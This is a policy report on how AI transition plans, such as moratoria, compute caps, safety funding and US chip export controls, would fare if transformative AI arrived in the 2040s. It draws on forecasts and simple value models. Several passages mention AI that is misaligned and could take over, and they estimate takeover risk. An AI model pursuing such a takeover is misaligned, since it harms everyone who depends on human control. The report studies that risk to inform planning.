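# Which AI transition plans would change if transformative AI arrived in the 2040s

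## Arrival dates in the plans, and the case for the 2040s

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilization. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its developers and users never intended), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what AI can do rather than by its effect on the world. AGI matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach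 one of these levels, ideally expressed as probabilities over a range of years rather than a single year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

Most of the best-known plans for the AI transition come from people who expected it within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner wanted tight security at the laboratories, rapid construction of American data centers and eventually a government-run project. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities had by then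 moved to 2028, and some co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s.

AI companies, which spend heavily on computing power and have safety policies for successive models, work from similar dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues in detail that the company's date was too early.

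Other authors want a halt, and not all of them expect transformative AI soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, calls for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which the group sets out in "AI 2040: Plan A". Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he also favors a moratorium on superintelligence, but he has a much later arrival date in mind.

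In this report, a "late arrival" means that transformative AI arrives between 2040 and 2049. We can ask what would happen to these plans in that case without believing that it will occur. Many well-informed forecasters expect a much earlier date, and they gained new reasons to in the autumn of 2026.

### What forecasters expect in late 2026

By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous ones, was about 2054. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared this and other forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very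 hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders' forecasts were the closest, though slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

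The best evidence for a late date comes from a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists that the Forecasting Research Institute polls every month. The panel's founding paper is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, using a demanding definition that appears in full in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

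The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI before 2040, 20% for 2040 to 2050, 20% for 2050 to 2065, 20% for 2065 to 2100, and 20% for no AGI before 2100. This breakdown is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions and no single expert necessarily holds that view, but by the panel's median forecast, arrival in the 2040s would not be late.

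Readers should be cautious about relying on the 2050 figure for two reasons. First, AI could double the pace of science while still failing at a tenth of the occupations in the definition of AGI. The experts seem to agree, since on average they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium", or higher, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Second, the panel's forecasts have tended to be too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd's comparison shows that the panel also expected slower progress than occurred on other benchmarks. An error of a few years on mathematics problems does not show how large the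 error will be on "every occupation", where the work is harder to score, but it is hard to see why the panel would err in the opposite direction there.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He takes the width of this range more seriously than its middle. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put even odds on AGI by 2033, using a definition that includes robotics but leaves out long independent projects. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which makes him one of the few prominent forecasters with a median in the 2040s.

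The AI Futures Project is at the other end, and it has repeatedly shortened its timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the dates only slightly that summer, but by November the group had shortened them much more. All its forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

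METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved them most. METR estimated that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

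How far the finding should move anyone's date depends on how much AI progress quickens when research labor speeds up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes growth in capability to more computing power for training and to better methods. Cotra calculates that for better methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of twelve times. If such a speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

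Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed this reading but came to doubt it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times on the same assumptions. Tadepalli thinks the true speedup is somewhat higher, and that extra compute for experiments explains much of the rest. The more important objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which people with long timelines mostly accept may come soon. They deny that mastery of every other kind of work must follow quickly.

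That objection leaves a late date possible but does not make it likely. Other observers have moved to much earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. A panel polled today would probably give earlier dates than the one polled in May. But even if the May panel's 20% for the 2040s fell by half, a 10% chance would be a lot to leave out of a plan on which so much depends.

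### Three routes to a late date

**Technical progress slows.** AI companies might automate most of their own research and still be slowed by other bottlenecks. Tadepalli mentions tasks whose results are hard to judge and a shortage of data from fields outside AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that compute for experiments could become a severe bottleneck later, although Anthropic's doubled pace shows that it is not one yet. Ord suggests a further delay after superintelligence. A brilliant system fresh out of a data center would be like a brilliant graduate, ready for an entry-level job in any field but without the experience that senior work requires. Gaining that experience might take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Given how fast AI is moving now, it would probably take several of these delays combined to push transformative AI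 into the 2040s.

**A missing idea takes a long time to find.** Ord distinguishes hill climbing, in which developers make many small changes and keep what works, from progress through rare new ideas, such as connectionism, which proposed building intelligence out of networks of simple units. Current models may well manage the hill climbing, but in July 2026 Ord thought they had not yet shown that they could produce the rare ideas. If AGI needs one or two such ideas, research could go ten times faster and still not produce it, and nobody could predict its date from a trend line. The many mathematical discoveries since July count somewhat against this argument, although, as Ord notes, proving a hard statement is different from inventing a new theory.

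**Governments delay on purpose.** The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters could be right about the technology, yet transformative AI might not arrive until 2045 if governments agreed to hold it back. The odds of this are the hardest to estimate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the people with the best record on AI capabilities have a much worse record on politics. In "AI 2027", for example, China centralizes its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete with one another.

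### Late arrival and slow takeoff

A late arrival date does not imply a slow takeoff, though the two are easily confused because both suggest more time. Davidson separates when AI will fully automate AI research from what happens next, and describes the second as a loop: more capable AI supplies more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which yields more capable AI. Whether each turn of the loop is faster than the last depends on how strong these links are, not on the calendar year, so a loop that starts in 2044 could finish in months.

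The routes to a late arrival imply different takeoff speeds. When overall progress slows, the takeoff tends to slow too. In "AI 2027", AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027; Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that at 65% of that pace the same stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If AI arrived late because an idea was missing, the takeoff might be faster than an early one, since whoever found the idea in 2044 could immediately try it on two more decades' worth of chips. Deliberate delay could make the takeoff faster or slower. Ord warns that compute could accumulate during a moratorium while many developers wait just below the limit, but he also thinks governments could prevent this by restricting the supply of chipmaking equipment.

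For some policies, the effect of a late date therefore depends on the route. The effects of export controls on China's chip industry, the risks of handing a government project to unknown future leaders, and the returns on treaties and slow investments all depend mainly on how many years pass, so conclusions about them hold on all three routes. The route matters more for compute caps. If algorithmic progress continues, developers need less compute each year for the same result, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive, whereas a general slowdown would keep it effective for longer. A moratorium is a cause of the delay on the third route, but on the other two it forbids something that developers could not yet build. Data centers built for AGI in 2028 disappoint their investors on any route, unless ordinary AI services bring in enough revenue to pay for them.

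Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI in steps and learning from each one, gains most if transformative AI is delayed by a gradual slowdown, because each system then resembles the next. If the delay comes from a missing idea, systems built on that idea would not resemble earlier ones. That case would also hurt alignment research on current language models the most, since they might turn out to be the wrong kind of system. AI needs to be governed in the meantime whatever causes the delay, but how powerful that AI will be depends on whether technical obstacles or a law is limiting it.

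## How a later date changes what a measure is worth

A ban on chip exports, a treaty and a training program for officials might all be worth having if transformative AI arrived in 2028. By 2045 their values could be far apart, because a treaty can collapse, a ban gives rivals time to find substitutes, and trainees take years to reach senior posts. A rough expression for a measure's value keeps these effects separate:

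V(T) = B × M(T) × S(T) × A(T) − C(T) + R(T)

V(T) is the measure's value if transformative AI arrives T years after the measure begins. For a measure adopted at the end of 2026, arrival in the 2040s means a T of 13 to 23. B is the good the measure would do at arrival if it were complete and intact and nobody had found a way around it. The other five terms depend on time.

M(T) is the share of the measure's full effect that has appeared by year T. It is close to 1 from the start for a licensing rule and close to 0 for years for a new research field. S(T) is the share that survives erosion, since laws lapse, staff leave and technical knowledge goes out of date even when nobody opposes the measure. A(T) is the share that remains after rivals have adapted. It falls toward zero as they find substitutes, and below zero if the search leaves them stronger than they would have been without the measure.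 C(T) is the yearly cost added up until arrival, minus any good the measure does in the meantime. R(T) is the value of being able to repair, tighten or drop the measure, and it is zero if nobody can change it.

These terms overlap in practice (a rival's adaptation may cause a treaty to collapse), and for most AI policies the inputs are guesses. The expression is still useful for identifying which guess a conclusion depends on.

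### A fragile measure and a slow one

If a measure works from its first day but has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of surviving five years and a 36% chance (0.95^20) of surviving twenty. Its chance of survival falls to 50% after about thirteen and a half years, which is the middle of 2040 for a measure adopted now.

A later arrival also raises the cost. If payments stop when the measure collapses, the expected cost is about 4.5 years of payments if transformative AI arrives in year five and 12.8 years of payments if it arrives in year twenty. Per unit of protection still in place at arrival, the measure costs about six times as much with the later date.

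An investment that yields nothing for eight years and has its full effect from then on is worthless if transformative AI arrives in year five. If AI arrives in year twenty and the investment has the same 5% yearly risk of failure as the fragile measure, it is worth 0.36, the same as that measure, so being slow is no advantage in itself. The investment is worth more only if it is less likely to fail, or if it keeps growing, as some fields and organizations do. With a 2% yearly chance of failure, its probability of surviving twenty years is 0.67.

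Even the more durable investment may be the wrong choice today, because that choice depends on how likely each arrival date is as well as on what would work best in the 2040s. Suppose both options cost the same and would do equal good, and that AI will arrive in either year five or year twenty. The investment is then the better choice only if the probability of arrival in year five is below about 29%.

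Being able to revise a measure can matter as much as making it sturdy. If lawmakers rebuild the fragile measure in year 15, its chance of standing in year 20 returns to 0.77. But they have to notice in time that their assumptions have changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, recommends setting observable triggers in advance. Two of its examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either should prompt a government to revise plans that assume a late date. The second trigger may be hard to observe, because AI companies hold the data and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it.

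Few people have tried to quantify erosion. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled a single funder who divides money between safety research and influence over AI developers. They assumed that influence fades at 25% a year, because the developers a funder knows today may not be the ones who build AGI. At that rate, influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, with 29% left after five years and less than 1% after twenty. They assumed that research loses value more slowly, at about 3% a year, which leaves 55% after twenty years. But they guessed that only 1% to 30% of work on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. These inputs are rough, and Cook spent no more than five minutes thinking about some of them.

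For a problem of medium difficulty, the funder in this model should spend about 30% of its capital a year during the 2020s if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. A later date slows spending considerably, but even 10% was several times what such funders were spending in 2022. The model leaves out most research done by others, and Cook and Corlouer consider this omission its biggest weakness, especially for late dates.

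### Which arrival dates give effort the most leverage

So far we have assumed that B, the good a measure does when it works, is the same for every date. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given date turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

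Taylor and MacAskill consider two ways to have an impact. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The second is to improve that future, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI does not take over. People who argue for focusing on early dates usually consider only how much risk someone can remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future is likely to go badly anyway.

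Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
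| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (1 = near-best) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of about three to five, but both rank 2035 highest. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but this does not change the ranking.) Most of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes from failures of reflection and bargaining, while most of MacAskill's comes from the values of whoever holds power.

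Several of these numbers reflect two risks that change in opposite directions as the date gets later. If AI research is automated early, takeoff is probably sudden, and a small group in the leading country could use it to seize control. If it is automated late, China is more likely to lead, and both authors put the risk of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance at about 50%. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of dominating its rivals in the 2027 case, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. In the 2045 case those figures fall to 35% and 7%, while China's chance of dominance rises from 10% to 50%. The American part of the risk therefore falls from 19 percentage points to 2, and the Chinese part rises from 5 to 25. The total is lowest in the 2035 case.

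The ranking depends heavily on that judgment about China. If Taylor's coup risk for the United States applied to both countries, the total would fall from 21% in 2027 to 9% in 2035 and 6% in 2045, and the latest date would be best on this count.

Taylor and MacAskill suggest different target dates for different kinds of work. They calculate that people trying to prevent a takeover should plan for AI arriving in 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could remove at least 29% more risk in the 2027 case by Taylor's figures, or 54% more by MacAskill's. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, because an early arrival leaves no time to train anyone else. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and with more time they might be able to hire AI workers in large numbers, so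 funders should plan for about 2035. For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively suggest 2045, because they expect takeover to be less likely by then and have no firm reason to think there will be less to improve.

All this rests on what the authors call a rough research note, and they describe several of the probabilities as "illegible guesses". They first expected the latest date to have the best future, but after the exercise they thought that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The division of labor between experts and funders is more reliable, because it follows from how quickly people and money can be put to use.

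### Planning for a wide range of dates

In 2014, when a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that most direct research on existential risk should wait. Distant problems are harder to foresee, so someone who spends a decade on one may pick the wrong problem, take the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that attracted more people or corrected the field's direction could be worth ten times as much early on. Money and political influence also hold their value better than specialized research, because people can redirect them once they know more. Some research has to start early because it involves a long series of steps, though Ord was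 less certain of this consideration than of any other.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, supplied an argument on the other side. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so an extra hour is worth less the more hours others will put in. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on its safety, and an hour aimed at that case counts for more. He compared AI within twenty years ("soon") with AI twenty to seventy years away ("later"):

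value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how well-aimed the work is) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on soon)

The median estimates from a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, they make work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the later case. A second model assumed that work done now keeps attracting more work. In that model, only the probabilities and the effort already spent matter. The medians were 0.22 and 3, which made work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. The estimates varied so much that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the result. In a note added to his essay, Ord accepted the argument for early direct work as a hedge and said the effect could be large.

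One of those inputs has since changed. In 2015 the researchers thought the early case much less likely than the later one, but many forecasters now think AI is more likely to arrive early than in the 2040s. If the two cases were equally likely and the other medians were unchanged, even the growth model would favor early work by three to one. But the other medians have probably changed too, because so much recent work already assumes an early date.

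In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord rejects two common responses to uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The first is to plan for whichever year is convenient. He thinks a minister who hears that the date could be anywhere from next year to 2050 should not do this, just as a mayor should not ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the transition is under way. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants. He worries that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He thinks that, as a group, they should also take on projects that need five years or more to produce results.

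Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk that the book comes too late removes only a fifth of its expected value. For options that take five to ten years, he guesses that someone's best choice would still be the best about half the time after such discounting. The discount depends on the forecast, so someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60% should expect the same book to keep 40% of its value.

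### Why early dates may deserve extra weight

Ord's calculation for the book counts every world equally. He concedes that this is too simple because direct work on AI safety gets less attention now than it will later, and in some cases that matters more than the chance of being late. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses this point to make the strongest reply to long-range planning.

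Levin starts with when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well before or after AI reaches any particular level. He borrows a rough estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. He then adjusts for how much difference one person can make, which is greater early on because few others are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies, techniques and politicians matter. He triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the last period, which includes the 2040s, loses about two thirds of its share.

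The weights can reverse a decision. Levin imagines a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and would then be 40% more effective until 2036. On the unweighted spread, the degree is worth slightly more than starting work now, by 103 to 100, but on the weighted spread it is worth less, by about 73 to 100. Ord's book also loses more of its value, about 43% instead of 20%, if worlds in which AI arrives within five years count three times.

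Levin admits that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question. Their direction is easier to defend than their size, at least for direct work, because Cotton-Barratt's model and Taylor and MacAskill's advice to experienced researchers both support it.

How dangerous someone thinks AI is also affects which arrival dates they should plan for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), points out that if AI will probably go well, most of the remaining danger lies in unusually early arrivals, so people should focus on those. If it will probably go badly, success may be realistic only if AI arrives late, and people should prepare for that. Delaney leans toward planning for a date earlier than the median, around the 30th percentile of one's own forecast. One of his reasons is that people who prepare for an early date can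 usually switch to slower plans if it passes, while people who prepare for a late date cannot get the lost years back. Switching later doesn't work for plans such as building a movement, which need the years from the start.

The case for extra weight also depends on the downsides of preparing early. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual argument: being unprepared in the early 2030s could be disastrous, whereas preparing in the 2020s for something that comes in 2050 only means investing too soon. The argument holds for technical staff in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums where countries can coordinate, all of which they consider useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. But it could be stretched to justify almost any precaution, and it is much weaker for rules that burden small companies or restrict open research every year, because the harm keeps growing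 and is hard to see.

A researcher can work on the case where transformative AI arrives early and leave the late case to others. A government has less freedom, because a law it passes with 2028 in mind may still be in force in 2045. Even if the law is no longer in force by then, it may have changed how the government's rivals behave. Extra weight on early dates can be a good reason to pass such a law, but its later drawbacks still count against it.

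## Export controls on AI chips

The United States limits China's access to finished AI chips, the machines that make them and, since November 19, 2026, chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centers. The aim is to keep American AI ahead as AI becomes more powerful. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, China will have had little time to find substitutes. If it arrives in 2045, China will have had 23 years since the first broad controls of October 2022, and the controls will have given it a strong reason to build its own chip industry in that time.

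### How each control slows a rival

Training and running large AI models takes many thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to sell the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese developer without them must train smaller models, take longer or serve fewer users. Developers usually take 6 to 12 months to obtain and install new chips and another 6 to 18 months to produce a model with them. A ban on sales therefore affects a rival's best models one to two and a half years later.

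Controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to manufacture such chips itself. The hardest to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has been unable to buy them since 2019. Its chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print fine patterns in several passes, which lowers output and ruins more chips. By about 2023, four years later, the lack of EUV was clearly holding back SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. A shortage of good chips takes another year or two to affect AI models, so a new restriction on machines would do little to Chinese AI before about 2031.

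Renting chips was the easiest way around both controls. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that for nearly twenty years the US government did not treat the sale of cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued the November rule. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centers to avoid the limits on shipments.

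Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that now requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that limit, while leading developers train on 100,000 or more. Linked data centers count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Its effect should be the quickest of all, because developers lose chips they are already using.

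### Four years of leaks and repairs

The chip rules have often needed fixing. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two early mistakes. Officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a speed that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. Meanwhile, the blacklisted Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

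The government tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the policy further by agreeing to license sales of the H200, a strong Nvidia chip, though well behind the newest generation. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

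Despite the leaks, the controls left China with far less computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The American chips were also better, so the gap in computing power was larger than the gap in chip numbers. About 41% of China's total were Huawei chips. The rest were mostly weakened models that Nvidia designed to satisfy the rules, including 790,000 that Chinese companies bought before the United States banned them in 2023.

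CSIS thinks national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips for a leading training run. It expected China to assemble clusters of several hundred thousand chips, and perhaps a million, by pooling smuggled, weakened and domestic ones. If a single model needs several million chips by 2030, as CSIS expected, pooling will no longer be enough. On this view, the controls become more effective in the late 2020s and remain so until China can produce millions of good chips.

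The first reports on the remote-access rule suggest that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on rented chips. Moonshot, which usually takes six months between major releases, expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI could have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. But the rule was only a week old when these reports appeared, and Moonshot's estimate was a forecast. American companies had also made it harder to train models on the answers of better ones (distillation), and one source partly blamed this for Z.AI's existing delay. The effects of the two measures will be hard to separate.

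Developers also adapt by making better use of the chips they have. Z.AI says a new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) match models about three or four times that size. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues from similar cases, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models, that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Efficient methods make any given capability harder to deny, but they do less to close the gap between leading developers, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods.

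| Control | Delay before it affects a rival's AI | How fast it has worn off so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Probably months | Too new to tell |
| Finished chips | One to two and a half years | Each version of the rules lasted one or two years before officials changed it |
| Chipmaking machines | About five years | After seven years without EUV machines, China has no working substitute, but it has begun to make its own advanced DUV machines |

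### How soon China could make its own

The controls on finished and rented chips will last only as long as Chinese chips remain much worse or much scarcer, which depends mainly on lithography.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which SMIC needs to print chips in several passes. But China makes only about five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even if China doubled its output every two years, it would not reach ASML's current output until about 2036. Chinese companies are much stronger in etching and deposition, two other steps in chipmaking.

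EUV is further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a light source for EUV machines that it said was made with 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's machines, and is only one component of an EUV machine. Experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn has yet to hear of anyone mass-producing chips with a less advanced lithography machine that China announced a few years ago.

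Earlier forecasts of fast progress have been too optimistic. Huawei reportedly hoped to make advanced chips with its own EUV machine in 2026 and mass-produce them in 2027, but in August 2026 China still had only a prototype that had made no chips. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first prototype machines in 2006 to mass production in 2019. If China takes as long from 2026, it will reach mass production around 2039. It could be faster because it knows the method works, or slower because it cannot buy many of the parts.

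These dates make a large Chinese handicap likely until the mid-2030s but give much less reason to expect one in 2045. ASML will keep improving its machines, so a Chinese EUV machine would narrow the gap without closing it. But China may find another route. CSIS mentions a different way of generating EUV light, new chip materials and training that spreads across many data centers. China can afford several attempts. Industry forecasts put its 2025 spending on chipmaking equipment at $38 billion, more than half as much as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

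### Why a late date might reverse the policy

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser when the United States introduced the 2022 controls. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best models. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".

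Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) uses their framework to defend the H200 sales. If superintelligence is near, a delay of a few years could decide who gets it first, but if it isn't, the controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. Brookings thought in February 2026 that AI progress had plateaued, which proved wrong in the following months. Its conditional argument could still hold if transformative AI arrives late.

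Sullivan and Feldman would not go as far. They consider controls valuable even without superintelligence if copying is hard and China is racing. In a world where superintelligence is possible, they think chip controls become "essentially useless" when China has a good alternative to American hardware. In their framework, how easily China can catch up matters at least as much as how far AI progress goes.

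A late arrival would probably mean living in two of the eight worlds in succession. AI would be useful but limited for fifteen or twenty years, and then transformative. Controls that helped during the first stage could push China to develop its own hardware, making it easy for China to catch up by the time the second stage began.

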